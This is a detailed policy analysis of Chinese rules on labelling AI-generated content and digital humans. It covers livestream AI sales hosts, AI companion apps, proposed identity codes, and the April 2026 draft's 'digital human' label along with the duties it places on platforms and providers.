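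The CAC knew that the matter needed attention, and in his February article Yu promised practical labelling guidelines for new applications, including digital virtual humans. The label "digital human", proposed in the April draft two months later, contains neither of the two parts the standard requires. According to Huang's guide, the label would also have to comply with the national rules on AI-generated content. "Digital human" alone would therefore not be enough for an AI-driven host.

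### How labels get lost

Metadata are easy to lose because they are separate from what people see and hear. When editing software re-encodes a video, it writes the pictures and sound into a new file, which has no implicit label unless the software also copies the AIGC field. A screen recording captures the picture on the display without using the original file, so its metadata describe only the recording. Reposting can also remove the label if an app compresses the video and discards its metadata.

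Removing the metadata label on purpose takes little skill. The guide for video files gives examples with ffmpeg and exiftool, two free programs that can write and delete metadata.

The problem also occurs outside China. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes an audit in which a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, but they did so inconsistently. The audit did not test Douyin, which has a legal duty to label, but it shows that machine-readable marks added at the source do not guarantee that viewers will see a notice.

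The Chinese rules deal best with labels lost on platforms. A platform that compresses an upload can read the implicit label first, and it must then write the result into the file's metadata. If every platform does so, a video can pass through several of them and remain labelled. This protection ends when the file goes through a screen recorder or an editing program along the way, because neither has to preserve the label.

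The explicit label inside the file then becomes important because it is part of the picture. A screen recording captures it, and a platform that spots it must mark the upload as suspected AI content. This works reasonably well for images, because cropping out the label also removes a strip of the picture. The protection is much weaker for video, because cutting off the first two seconds leaves a clip with no label of either kind. Repeating the label later in the video would help, but the standard makes repeats optional.

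If both labels are gone, the platform can rely only on the uploader's declaration and its own detection. Someone who removed the labels is unlikely to declare anything. The ban on malicious removal covers them only if someone can show that the clip once had a label.

A watermark would survive many of these steps because it is embedded in the picture or sound itself. Yu called watermarking a robust solution but said it demands more technical skill than many small and medium-sized platforms have. He listed it among the techniques the authorities would continue to develop. His objection is easier to accept for small platforms than for the large companies that run the most popular generators, and the Measures could have required watermarks from those companies alone.

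The standard also reserves two entries to guard against someone altering a label or moving it to another file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata* describes a guide to filling them in. A provider can add a digital signature, which lets others check that the label is genuine. It can also tie the label to the content with a hash, a short code computed from the data, or with a fingerprint of the content. If someone copied a signed label from an AI video to a genuine one, the hash or fingerprint would not match that video's content.

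These checks are optional, so a label without a signature may still be genuine. They also fail once the metadata are removed, because the signature is lost too. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Union's code of practice calls for AI companies to offer the public free detection tools for such cases. The Labelling Measures do not require this.

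## Rules for AI sales hosts and AI companions, late 2025 to July 2026

For five months, it was unclear how long a virtual sales host must show its label, until rules on livestream selling took effect on 1 February 2026. They require sellers to keep reminding viewers that the host is AI-generated. Rules on AI companions followed in July. In January, the industry ministry had also proposed a registered identity for each digital human, which would help officials find the company behind it but would not by itself warn viewers.

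### A continuous notice for sales hosts

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the CAC issued *直播电商监督管理办法* (2025), the Livestream Measures, by joint order on 18 December 2025. They cover the sale of goods and services through live video or audio. *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector, Includes AI Hosts* (Zhang, 2026) puts this trade at more than 4.5 trillion yuan a year and reports that the new rules regulate virtual hosts for the first time. The measures are the first rules on livestream selling to do so, but the 2020 and 2022 rules on synthetic media already covered most such hosts in general terms.

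Article 37 applies to anyone who sells by livestream using images or video of a person generated by "AI or other technology". The seller must label the figure as national rules require and "continuously notify consumers" (持续向消费者提示) of how it was made. A shopper who joins partway through should therefore get the same notice as one who saw the opening. Because Article 37 deals specifically with livestream selling, it takes precedence over the general labelling rules, so a two-second label is not enough.

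The wording of Article 37 is slightly ambiguous. Article 26 of the Livestream Measures requires sellers to "continuously display" (持续展示) their name, address and contact details, or a link to them, in a prominent way. Article 37 uses "notify" instead of "display" and omits "prominent", so a seller could claim that a spoken reminder every few minutes is continuous enough. But many shoppers leave a stream within a few minutes, and on-screen text is easy to add, so few sellers have much reason to rely on this argument.

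AI sales hosts already have to carry a label that stays on screen. The April draft would require the words "digital human" in addition to the existing notice about AI, and would make more companies responsible for showing those words.

The rules are again hard to apply to a human-driven host. Ordinary computer graphics could count as "other technology". But Article 37 refers sellers to national labelling rules, and the Labelling Measures cover only AI content, so the seller has a fair argument for leaving the notice off.

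### Who is responsible for the host

Article 37 binds the "livestream room operator", meaning the person or company that opens the sales stream. In the face-cream example, this is the cosmetics brand, and an agency that runs the stream has the same duties. If the virtual host breaks the law in another way, such as by claiming an invented medical benefit, the operator that manages or uses the host is liable unless another rule provides otherwise.

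The drafters probably added this liability clause because the Livestream Measures define a host as a natural person, so many of the rules for hosts do not fit software. For example, the platform must obtain a host's verified name and identity card number before the first stream, and must keep checking the host's identity after that. A computation-driven host has no identity card, and the Measures provide no substitute.

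Supervision has a similar gap. The operator must correct a human host's slips of the tongue on the spot, but the Measures contain no matching duty for a virtual host's mistakes. They do require the operator to manage interactions in the stream in real time, so a brand streaming overnight would need someone awake or software that can do this.

Article 37 does not require Douyin to add the notice itself. Douyin must still monitor streams and act against illegal conduct, including leaving the notice off an AI host, for example by limiting a stream's audience or suspending the stream. Douyin must also take effective measures against sellers who use AI to impersonate other people or spread false claims.

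Platforms must keep recordings of sales streams for at least three years after a transaction, so an inspector can later check whether the notice stayed up. The recording also makes the result hard for the seller to dispute.

A seller who omits the notice is normally ordered to correct the problem first. A fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan follows only if the seller refuses or the case is serious, and only where no law or administrative regulation already sets a penalty. Market regulators and cyberspace offices at county level and above can enforce the rule, and the cyberspace offices may also order a suspension of service.

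### What counts as an AI companion

Companion apps raise a different problem, because users may know they are talking to software and still become attached to it. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 schoolchildren in seven provinces and cities. Nearly half turned to AI when something was troubling them.

In April 2026, the CAC and four other central bodies issued rules on AI companions, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like Interactive AI Services (the Companion Measures). Jiang (2026) reported this in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, and the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) has translated the full text into Japanese.

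The Companion Measures apply to a service that meets all of these conditions:

- it uses AI and is open to the public in China;
- it simulates a natural person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication;
- it provides sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support.

The rules do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or scientific research if these do not involve sustained emotional interaction. The CAC's December 2025 draft had neither the word "sustained" nor this list of exclusions, so it might have covered a customer-service bot with a warm manner.

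The final text does not specify how long or how frequent an interaction must be to count as "sustained". Duan and colleagues at Han Kun put a single customer-service conversation outside the rules and long-term companionship inside them. Most products between those two are harder to classify. A virtual sales host that answers questions about face cream is probably outside the rules, but one that remembers regular customers and asks about their personal lives might not be.

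Dong 董 and Wang 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules' definitions and the unclear position of the companies they bind. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. The December draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to offer such a service, but the final text doesn't define the term. This matters when one company runs the app, another supplies the model and a user has designed the character.

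The Companion Measures cover companions without a face or body, including text-only ones. According to Duan and colleagues, the Companion Measures address risks from how software treats its user, while the April draft addresses risks from whose identity the software appears under. They think users can develop stronger feelings for a companion without a visible body, because they imagine the rest. The "digital human" label would not apply to those companions. A companion with a realistic face on a video call would come under both sets of rules, while a human-driven figure would come only under the April draft.

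### Notices and pop-ups in companion apps

Article 18 of the Companion Measures requires providers to comply with the AI labelling rules and to take "effective measures" to make clear that the user is dealing with AI and not a natural person. The two duties overlap, but a label on a picture concerns how the picture was made, while this notice concerns whether a person or an AI is replying.

The CAC softened several of the reminders between the draft and the final text, and strengthened the penalties.

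| | December 2025 draft | Final Companion Measures |
|---|---|---|
| General notice that the user is dealing with AI | Prominent | By "effective measures", together with existing AI labels |
| Pop-up or similar reminder that AI generates the replies | At first use, at each new login and on signs of over-dependence | Only on signs of over-dependence or addiction |
| Reminder after two hours of continuous use | To take a break, by pop-up or similar means | To watch the time, by pop-up, in the conversation or by similar means; repeated every two hours |
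| Simulating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines of their own | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusal to correct or serious cases; 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the service harms someone's life or health |

Losing the word "prominent" probably matters little, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions already require a prominent label on services that simulate a person and may confuse the public. The labelling standard also requires the label to stay visible on a chat screen. The missing login pop-up is a larger change. An adult who talks to a virtual boyfriend for five hours would get reminders about the time after two hours and again after four, but would get a pop-up about AI only if the provider noticed signs of dependence.

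The Companion Measures require providers to recognise over-dependence but do not set a threshold for it, and many providers earn more from users who stay longer. The confusion test in the Deep Synthesis Provisions creates the same conflict of interest.

Experts disagree about how much it helps to notify users that they are talking to a machine. Duan and colleagues expect users who clearly know this to be much less likely to become emotionally dependent. Yao Rong, an education professor at East China Normal University, told People's Daily Overseas Edition that children may gradually stop caring whether they are talking to a machine, as long as it responds. Yao also warned that pop-ups do not prove a platform has done its duty if the product's design encourages dependence.

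Neither cites an experiment. Yao's account seems more plausible for long relationships, since a user who has seen the same notice every day for a year learns nothing new from it. Besides requiring notices, the Companion Measures ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, require a guardian's consent for other companion services to children under 14, and forbid providers from making emotional dependence a goal of the service.

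Some companies withdrew features when the rules took effect. Cui 崔 (2026) reported in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* that the chatbots Doubao and Qwen would end their custom-agent features, including user-created characters, on 15 July. Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment. But Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, linked the closures to the agents' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can produce the sustained emotional interaction that the Companion Measures regulate. Checking a huge number of user-made characters would also have been expensive.

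Other services added identity checks. In August, People's Daily Overseas Edition found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood asked users whether they were adults and required those who said yes to enter a name, an identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. Some platforms also locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The identity checks show who is using the app but not who made the character on the screen.

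### An identity code for each digital human

The industry ministry plans a mandatory identity-code standard for digital humans themselves. It would include rules for registering and managing them, under the slogan "one person, one code" (一人一码). Sihan reported the ministry's complaint that the internet was full of digital humans of unknown origin. A code would let officials quickly trace a troublesome digital human to the party responsible.

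The "digital human" label works like the red L on a learner driver's car in Britain, which is the same on every car and which other drivers understand at a glance. The identity code would work like a number plate, which is different on every car and means little to passers-by but lets the police find the registered keeper.

The existing metadata label partly serves this purpose, but it gives each piece of content its own number, so two videos of the same virtual host have different numbers. An identity code would identify the host and could stay the same across videos, live streams, accounts and platforms.

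A fraudster could copy the cosmetics brand's host and open a fake shop. Both streams could truthfully show the words "digital human", so the label would not help shoppers tell which was genuine. Platforms could block the copy if they checked codes against a register of authorised accounts. A code only printed on the screen would not help, because the fraudster could copy that too.

Humanoid robots already have a comparable system. People's Daily Online's *人形机器人有了“身份证”* (2026) describes a registration platform and a standard, launched under an industry ministry committee, that give each robot a permanent 29-character code. By early June the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies. When a technician replaces a key part, the standard requires the robot to be relinked to its code and then retested.

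Digital humans would be harder to register because they are easy to copy and alter. A provider may rent the same face to a hundred shops, each with its own voice and script, all live at the same time. If the face gets one code, an investigator can find the provider but not the shop. If each shop's version gets its own code, the register needs a new entry whenever a shop changes the settings. The ministry would have to decide what counts as one digital human before "one person, one code" could work.

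Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology Standard on Metaverse Classification and Identification* (2026) records a public consultation from 26 to 30 January on whether to start the project. As of May, the database still listed the plan as "processing consultation" and showed no step after 30 January.

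## The April 2026 draft and its "digital human" label

The "digital human" label already exists as a draft rule, unlike the planned identity code. According to Huang's guide, Article 13 of the April draft requires the provider, the service user and the distribution platform to keep a prominent label containing the words "digital human" (数字人) in the area where the figure appears, from the start of the service. They must also follow the national rules on labelling AI content.

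### Article 13, phrase by phrase

The draft requires the label from the start of the service (自数字虚拟人服务开始), so it can't appear only when a viewer asks whether the host is real. In a sales stream, the digital human service presumably starts when the virtual host goes on air. If a saleswoman presents face cream until midnight and a virtual host then takes over, the brand would have to add the label at midnight. Showing it earlier would label a real person as a digital human.

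The label has to be in the figure's display area (展示区域), so a line in the product description or on the seller's profile page would not be enough. "Display area" could mean the whole video window or only the part of the picture the figure occupies. The difference matters for a product film with a small presenter in one corner, or for a stream with two virtual hosts. A single label visible alongside both hosts would serve the purpose, but a strict inspector could ask for one beside each.

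Huang's wording would let a company either put the words in the video itself or have an app overlay them. Words in the video itself remain when someone downloads it or cuts a clip from the middle, so trimming the first two seconds would no longer remove the only visible label. An overlay disappears once the file leaves the app, although a screen recording would still capture it.

The draft uses two terms to set how long the label must be shown. 全程 means for the whole course of the service and 持续 means without a break, so neither an opening notice nor a reminder every half hour would be enough. It is less clear whether the label must stay up during a close-up of the product, when the host's voice often continues. The service is still running, but the figure has no display area. Leaving the label up is safer and has no downside for the brand.

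The label must also be prominent (显著), which Huang takes to mean impossible to overlook. Huang thinks this matters especially in retail, because sellers often make digital humans as lifelike and trustworthy as possible to increase sales, and shoppers then mistake them for people. The sentence sets no minimum size or colour. An AI-generated host would still need an AI label, with letters as tall as the labelling standard requires, and a company could sensibly use the same height for "digital human". For a figure made without AI, "prominent" would be the only requirement for the label's size and colour.

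The label must contain the characters 数字人 but may include others. A label that said only "virtual host" (虚拟主播) would not comply. On a literal reading, neither would the draft's own full term, 数字虚拟人, because the characters for "virtual" split the required phrase. The label for an AI-driven host must also include the words required by the labelling standard. "AI生成数字人" (AI-generated digital human) would satisfy both requirements.

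The last clause, on the national rules for AI content, can hardly add anything for a figure that involves no AI. Otherwise, a company would have to label the work of a performer and a team of animators "AI-generated". Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) describes this clause as covering only providers and service users, while Huang's version also includes distribution platforms. The difference has little practical effect, because the Labelling Measures already give platforms their own duties.

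CTILS also lists three kinds of regulated party, but it includes technical supporters instead of Article 13's distribution platforms. Technical supporters have other duties under the draft, such as registering some algorithms with the authorities. On the face-cream stream, one visible label should be enough for the provider, the brand and Douyin together, because repeating it would not help the shopper.

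### Figures that only present

News reports disagree about which digital humans would need the label. Reuters reported that it would go on all virtual human content. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026), an article in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, tied the label to interactive services, including voice chat. By Tang's account, a virtual newsreader that only reads a script could appear without the label.

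Reuters's account is closer to the draft's text. Neither Huang's wording nor Digital Policy Alert's summary makes the label depend on interaction, and Duan and colleagues also describe a label displayed throughout, with no exception for figures that only present. The draft's definition of a digital human supports this reading. It joins voice, behaviour, interaction and personality with "or", so a figure can qualify without being able to interact. Huang's guide has a separate category for non-interactive figures, which companies use for one-way presentations.

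Tang may have mistaken an example of a covered service for a condition. A continuous label is useful in a conversation because a conversation has no fixed length and the user may leave and resume it. But a voice chat would need the "digital human" label only if the user could also see a figure.

Reuters's phrase is also slightly too broad because the draft, as Digital Policy Alert describes it, applies to internet services offered to the public in China. A virtual instructor that a bank uses only to train its own staff would probably be outside the rules, even if the same figure needed a label in the bank's customer app.

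### What the label would add to earlier rules

GALA's *New Draft Rules for Digital Avatars and Virtual Humans in China*, a note for advertisers, describes the draft as extending and elaborating existing rules. This is fair for AI sales hosts, which already need a continuous notice, but it understates the change for most other digital humans.

| | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Labelling Measures and standard | Livestream Measures | April draft | Effect of the draft |
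|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed service that may confuse the public | The same test for providers; any AI-generated content for uploaders | A person's image, generated by AI or other technology, in a sales stream | Any digital human in an online service to the public | Adds figures made without AI and drops the confusion test; narrower in covering only human-like figures |
| Wording | None fixed | "AI" or 人工智能, with 生成 or 合成 | As national rules require | Must contain 数字人 | Adds a second required phrase |
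| Duration | None fixed | At least 2 seconds for video; continuous on interactive screens | Continuous notice | Continuous from the start of the service | Adds for recorded video; largely repeats for sales streams and chat screens |
| Place | A reasonable position or area | For video, the opening picture and the area around the player | None fixed | The figure's display area | Narrows the choice of places |
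| Who must label | Providers | Providers; also uploaders and platforms when content is published | The operator of the sales stream | Providers, service users and distribution platforms | Adds a shared duty to show the same label |

The most important change is to what triggers the labeling requirement. Providers would no longer decide for themselves whether viewers might be fooled. An inspector would need to show only that the figure is a digital human and that the label is missing.

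Viewers would see the biggest change in recorded video. The cosmetics brand's thirty-second AI advertisement now needs a label in the picture for two seconds. Under the draft, it would need one for all thirty if a virtual presenter appeared the whole time. A twenty-minute lesson by a virtual teacher would need the label throughout. An AI video of a mountain lake would keep its two-second label because it shows no human figure.

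An AI sales host would see the smallest change, because the brand could comply by adding three characters to the notice it already shows.

### Which figures count as digital humans

Biometric Update's *China’s draft rules on AI ‘virtual humans’ target biometric deepfakes* equates digital humans with AI chatbots and gives the personas of ChatGPT and Grok as examples. This description wrongly excludes figures that a performer controls and includes text-only chatbots, which don't simulate a human appearance. CGTN (2026) describes digital humans more accurately as human-like figures made by "AI, digital modeling or graphics technology".

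Under the definition in Huang's guide, a digital human simulates human appearance and exists in a non-physical world. Its makers use computer graphics, digital image processing or AI, a person or a computer drives it, and it has features such as a voice, behaviour, the ability to interact or a personality.

A virtual singer whose movements come from a performer in a motion-capture suit clearly meets this definition. If a platform streams her concert, the words "digital human" would have to stay on screen the whole time she appears, even if the performer sings entirely live and the animators built her without AI. A hologram show in a theatre with no online broadcast would probably fall outside the draft, because it is not an internet service.

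A cartoon mascot is harder to classify. Huang treats cartoon figures as one of the main types of digital human and notes that most are original characters owned by brands. A cartoon shop assistant with a human face and body would therefore need a label, even though no customer would mistake her for a real employee. A talking cat in an apron may not need one. It has a voice and a personality, but the definition also requires a human appearance, and clothes and an upright walk may not be enough.

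The draft's definition fits cartoons better than the official explanation does. Wang Meiying 王美莹 (2026), in *数字虚拟人治理有了可行性前瞻性方案*, quotes Sun Mingxi, vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court, as saying that the draft's central concern was the risk from "high realism" (高逼真), but the definition sets no minimum level of realism. A company could cite Sun's comment to argue that its cartoon is harmless, but it would be relying on a newspaper interview against the wording of the rule.

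A wider problem with the definition is that, read literally, it covers video game characters, whether a computer or a player controls them. A computer-controlled shopkeeper in an online role-playing game would count because she has a human body, a voice and programmed behaviour, and so would a player's own human-looking character. The label would tell players nothing, since they already know these characters are part of a game.

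The best argument for leaving games out is that a game company provides a game that contains human figures, not a digital human service. The same argument would exempt a film on a streaming site. He et al. count computer-generated film characters as virtual humans, but few people would describe watching a film as using a virtual human service. The argument is weaker for games because Huang, reading Article 3, names them among the fields in which digital human services must also follow the industry's own rules. Some services in games therefore presumably fall under the draft. A virtual guide that talks to players about their accounts would more plausibly be covered than a villager in the background.

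Face swapping raises the question of how much of a person must be artificial for the label to apply. Suppose the brand films a real saleswoman and uses AI to replace her face with an invented one. The result could count as edited footage of a person, because the body, gestures and room are real. It could also count as a human-driven figure, because the new face follows her movements. A 2022 guide to deep synthesis by Duan, Xu and Wang supports the second reading, since it treats face replacement as a way of creating a virtual human's appearance.

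Whether a face-swapped presenter counts as a digital human affects only part of the company's duty, because face swapping already requires an AI label when it may confuse the public. If the presenter does count, the company would also have to add the "digital human" label and keep it on screen. Beauty filters are harder to classify. Smoothing the skin does not create a new figure, and replacing the whole face probably does, but sellers can choose almost any setting in between.

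A voice-only agent is outside the definition, however human it sounds, but the existing rules on synthetic voices still apply to it. Adding a still portrait to the call screen probably would not change this, since the portrait is not animated. If the portrait's lips moved with the speech, the agent would be a digital human and would need the label.

The CAC could solve several of these problems by limiting the label to highly realistic figures. This would match Sun's account of the draft's purpose and exempt most cartoons and many game characters. But providers would have to judge whether their figures were realistic enough to need a label, much as they now judge whether viewers might be confused. An express exemption for ordinary game and film characters would be easier to apply and would give sales hosts fewer excuses to go unlabeled.

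### Performers and software under the same label

The main argument for giving human-driven and computation-driven figures the same label is that viewers see no difference. For example, a provider can have a performer control a virtual host until midnight and software control it afterwards, without changing its face. "Digital human" would be accurate throughout, whereas a label that depended on who or what controlled the figure would have to change at the handover, and an inspector watching the stream could not tell whether it had changed on time.

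A common label also closes a loophole. If human-driven figures were exempt, a company caught without a label could claim that a performer had been in control. Officials would need staff records or software logs to check that claim, whereas under Article 13 they can start with a recording of the screen.

The shared label also fits Duan and colleagues' view that the draft is about whose identity a figure presents. If a shopper thinks a virtual woman recommending face cream has used it on her own skin, the shopper is mistaken whether a performer or a program controls the figure.

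The argument against the shared label is that it may deny performers credit for their work. Many people use "digital human" for figures that AI operates, so a viewer who sees the words under a virtual singer may conclude that a program is singing, even when a person is performing live. This fits badly with another aim of the draft, which Sun told Wang Meiying is to protect the rights of workers behind human-driven figures. Those workers could reasonably ask for a label that acknowledges them.

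Viewers can lose useful information too. Someone describing an illness or a debt to a virtual adviser may speak more freely if they believe only software is listening. If a performer is controlling the figure, another person hears everything, and the user would not learn this from the "digital human" label.

The mislabelling problem can be fixed without a different rule for human-driven figures. Because Article 13 requires only that the label contain 数字人, a company could write "真人驱动数字人" (human-driven digital human). The CAC could require the extra words in private conversations, where the presence of another person matters most, and leave them optional for concerts. Companies would have to remove the extra words whenever software took over, but if they forgot, the 数字人 part of the label would still be correct.

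CTILS also objects more broadly to uniform duties, and proposes lighter obligations for small businesses and for individuals who use digital humans in personal creative projects. Hobbyists who stream behind an animated face would count as service users and have the same labelling duty as a national retailer. The objection is stronger for the draft's monitoring and staffing requirements than for the label, because a hobbyist can add the label's three characters to a screen in a minute but can't easily run a system for detecting risks.

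### The other rules and the draft's status

The draft has 27 articles in five chapters, according to Huanqiu's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. A person would have to consent to the use of their face or voice separately from any other agreement, and Duan and colleagues add that the figure must be deregistered if the person withdraws consent. The draft protects names, including well-known stage names and online names. According to Wang Meiying, anyone "reviving" the dead must respect their wishes in life and their close relatives' rights, and heroes and martyrs may not be used commercially. According to Biometric Update, the ban on virtual intimacy for minors covers simulated relatives as well as romantic partners, and the draft forbids content that threatens national security or contradicts the official version of history. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*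 also mentions security assessments and stronger data protection. The draft sets penalties for violations, but it also encourages the use of digital humans in every field.

The CAC accepted comments for just under five weeks. No final version was known by early December, but there is little evidence about the autumn. Chen's appeal for quick adoption shows only that the measures were still a draft in early August. A company should check the CAC's website for a signed order before assuming that Article 13 is still a proposal.

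Some of the draft's contents could become law through other rules. On 18 September, Guan 关 (2026) reported in *未成年人用网拟定新规* that new draft rules on minors' internet use would also forbid virtual partner services. The Companion Measures already ban such services for minors when AI provides them. The existing rules have no comparable substitute for the "digital human" label. If the CAC dropped Article 13, AI figures would keep their AI labels, but many human-driven figures could continue without any label.

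## What platforms, providers and account holders would have to do

The April draft would spread responsibility for a single livestream over several companies, most of which already have duties under older rules. For example, a cosmetics brand might stream on Douyin with a computation-driven host that has the face and voice of a real actress. The brand rents the host from a provider, which built it with a technical supporter's speech engine.

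The table shows who would have to act at each step if the CAC adopted the draft unchanged. The last column follows Huang's guide and CTILS.

| Step | Who must act | Main rules already in force | What the April draft would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling the actress | Whoever uses her face and voice data, here the provider and the brand | Civil Code; Personal Information Protection Law | Article 7: separate consent for modelling, after full notice |
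| Algorithm filing | Provider and technical supporter | Deep Synthesis Provisions | Article 21: the same duty for digital human services |
| Declaring the host to Douyin | Brand | Labelling Measures, Article 10 | Nothing |
| Label on screen | Brand and provider | Livestream Measures, Article 37; Labelling Measures, Article 4 | Article 13: the words "digital human" throughout, with Douyin also responsible |
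| Metadata | Provider, then Douyin | Labelling Measures, Articles 5 and 6 | Nothing |
| Monitoring | Brand and Douyin | Livestream Measures, Articles 13 and 31 | Article 15: risk monitoring and emergency plans at the provider and the brand |
| Records | Douyin | Livestream Measures, Article 16 | Article 15: logs at the provider and the brand |
| Complaints | Douyin | Livestream Measures, Article 20 | A complaints channel at the provider |
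| Reposted clips | Whoever posts the clip, and the platform that carries it | Labelling Measures, Articles 6 and 10 | Article 13: the label for the whole clip |

### Consent before anyone builds the host

The Personal Information Protection Law already requires separate consent for sensitive data such as face scans, so the actress's signature on a general contract would not be enough. Huang warns that a brand can't assume an endorsement contract also lets it build, train, copy and run a digital version of the endorser. If an agency signs on the actress's behalf, the brand still has to get her own consent.

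She may also withdraw her authorisation. Huang therefore advises companies to agree in advance how long the authorisation lasts, how they will take the figure offline after a withdrawal, which data they will delete and what will happen to old recordings. The contract should also list the products, regions and channels it covers, and say whether anyone may retrain the model. These terms can make a withdrawal orderly but can't take away her right to withdraw. If she withdrew at 10 p.m. on the night of the stream, the brand would have to switch to a human host or end the stream early.

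The brand could avoid the problem by using an invented face. In *为数字角色“建档”破解商业化监管溯源难题*, a Legal Daily article on digital characters in AI dramas, Sun 孙 (2026) describes performers who license a digital double within fixed limits and creators who model a character with no real person behind it. Sun also found dramas that blended stars' features into supposedly new faces and then used those faces to sell goods. Huang thinks a close resemblance is enough to require authorisation, so the brand should check whom its invented host looks like.

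Douyin's parent group already collects evidence about such faces in animated dramas. In August 2026 it issued a guide to registering the dramas' virtual characters, which the entertainment blog 新腕儿 (2026) described in *抖音系确权虚拟形象！虚拟人也有“身份证”？*. For a character based on a real person, the rights holder must submit that person's identity number and photograph, and the person must know about it. For a character adapted from an existing work, the rights holder must submit the name and a picture of the original. Proof of ownership is optional for an original character.

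The group could extend this system to sales hosts fairly easily. But an identity number and a photograph identify the actress without proving that she consented. Someone who had stolen both could register her face, so the platform would also need to contact her or see a signed authorisation.

### Filings and contracts

An algorithm filing is a registration with the CAC that describes a service's algorithm and its purpose. Under Article 21, providers must file if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and technical supporters must follow the same procedure. Huang notes that local cyberspace offices interpret this test broadly, so it could cover even a host that sells face cream. According to the note for advertisers on Mondaq, providers that meet the test would also need a security assessment. Article 12 of the Labelling Measures requires them to include material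 about their labels in both the filing and the assessment, which gives officials a chance to spot a badly designed label before the public sees it.

The brand would probably not need its own filing for this stream. According to Huang, retailers that use digital humans on platforms such as Douyin can rely to some extent on the platform's licences and account system. If the brand ran the host on its own website or app, it would need to check more, including whether it must file an algorithm itself. It might also need a telecommunications licence if it let customers create their own digital humans there.

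The April draft would require the provider to sign agreements with its technical supporter and with the brand, covering content security and the handling of data. Huang recommends a fuller contract between the brand and its supplier, with terms on:

- whether the actress's authorisation is genuine, complete and still valid;
- permission to use the training material, and ownership of the figure, the voice and what they produce;
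- responsibility for cybersecurity, content and personal data;
- keeping filings and licences valid;
- who adds the AI label and who adds the "digital human" notice;
- complaints, infringement notices, emergency shutdowns and access to logs;
- compensation, correction and termination if the supplier fails in these duties.

Huang also suggests attaching two documents to the contract, a set of AI compliance terms and the actress's signed authorisation.

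The contract between provider and brand should cover the label in more detail than most contracts will. The provider could promise that its software won't start a stream without the label, and the brand could promise to check that the label is visible on an ordinary phone at 9 p.m. and after every change of scene. If the label still went missing, the contract would determine which company paid the other, but the authorities could still penalise both.

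### One label for three hours

For this picture, the labelling standard requires text at least 54 pixels tall (5% of 1,080), shown for at least two seconds. Article 13 would require a label throughout the three-hour stream. In practice, little would change for the brand, since AI sales hosts already need a continuous notice.

The combined label "AI生成数字人" (AI-generated digital human) should satisfy both texts, because the standard does not forbid additional words. It would also give shoppers the information that the Livestream Measures require. The CAC could remove any doubt by giving this wording as an example, as the standard does with "AI生成" for text.

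The label would take up little space. A Chinese character is about as wide as it is tall, so at the minimum size the five characters would need 270 pixels and the letters "AI" roughly another 54. At 324 pixels, the label would span 30% of the picture's width, but it would cover only 0.8% of its area, so a brand could hardly argue that it hides the product.

Finding a good place for the label is harder. The standard requires it to be at an edge or corner of the picture, and the draft requires it to be in the area where the figure appears. An edge beside the figure would meet both requirements. But livestream apps put buttons, comments and product cards over the picture, and these could hide a label in a bottom corner. The provider may not notice, because its software shows the picture without them.

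A poor connection should not make the letters too small. If Douyin sends a smaller picture of 720 by 1,280 pixels, the letters shrink to 36 pixels, which is exactly 5% of the picture's shorter side.

The combined label does not replace the metadata or the notice that Douyin must place around the content, and the brand must still declare the host.

### When the host says something false

If a shopper asks whether the cream is good for eczema and the host replies that it cures it, the brand should correct the claim at once, because it is supposed to manage the stream's interactions as they happen. Douyin must monitor streams too. Article 11 of the Livestream Measures requires it to use closer technical monitoring and live patrols for sellers with many followers, large sales or repeated violations, and for goods that affect people's life and health. That last group would presumably include a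 medicated cream but might not include an ordinary moisturiser.

Under the draft, a provider that discovers illegal activity could respond by checking identities, issuing warnings, restricting features or ending the service, according to CTILS. If the risk is serious, the provider would have to suspend the service immediately, deregister the digital human and deal with the consequences.

Deregistration could affect other shops that rent the same face and did nothing wrong. It would be sensible to withdraw only the brand's version, with its script and settings. But if the shared speech model generated the false claim of a cure, the other shops' hosts may make the same claim, and the provider would have to correct the model for all customers.

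Chen summarises the draft's approach to liability as "whoever actually controls it is finally responsible", and praises it for stopping companies from shifting the blame. The principle is easy to apply to a performer in a motion-capture suit who makes up a medical claim on the brand's instructions. It is harder to apply to a computation-driven host, which the brand and the provider both partly control. The brand supplies the product information, and the provider's model composes the answer.

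For sales streams, the Livestream Measures make the brand liable unless another rule provides otherwise. The brand can then try to recover its losses from the provider, but it would need a record of the shopper's question, the product information and the model's exact reply. The logging duty would therefore help the brand as well as the authorities. The brand and the provider would be prudent to keep their logs for three years, as Douyin must keep its recordings.

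A shopper who believed the claim could complain to Douyin, which would have to have a clear complaints procedure with time limits. Douyin should monitor a seller more closely after receiving many complaints about them. It would also have to watch for people who abuse the complaints system, such as a rival seller who reports the host every night.

The actress might also complain, for example if the brand had used her face for a product outside the contract. Under the Civil Code, a platform that receives such a complaint forwards it to the person accused and takes necessary measures, such as blocking the content. Xiangxiang Ma, the lawyer who wrote the CTILS analysis, worries that the draft's rules on complaints and emergency suspension could extend platforms' liability beyond this, and wants the CAC to explain how the draft fits with the Code.

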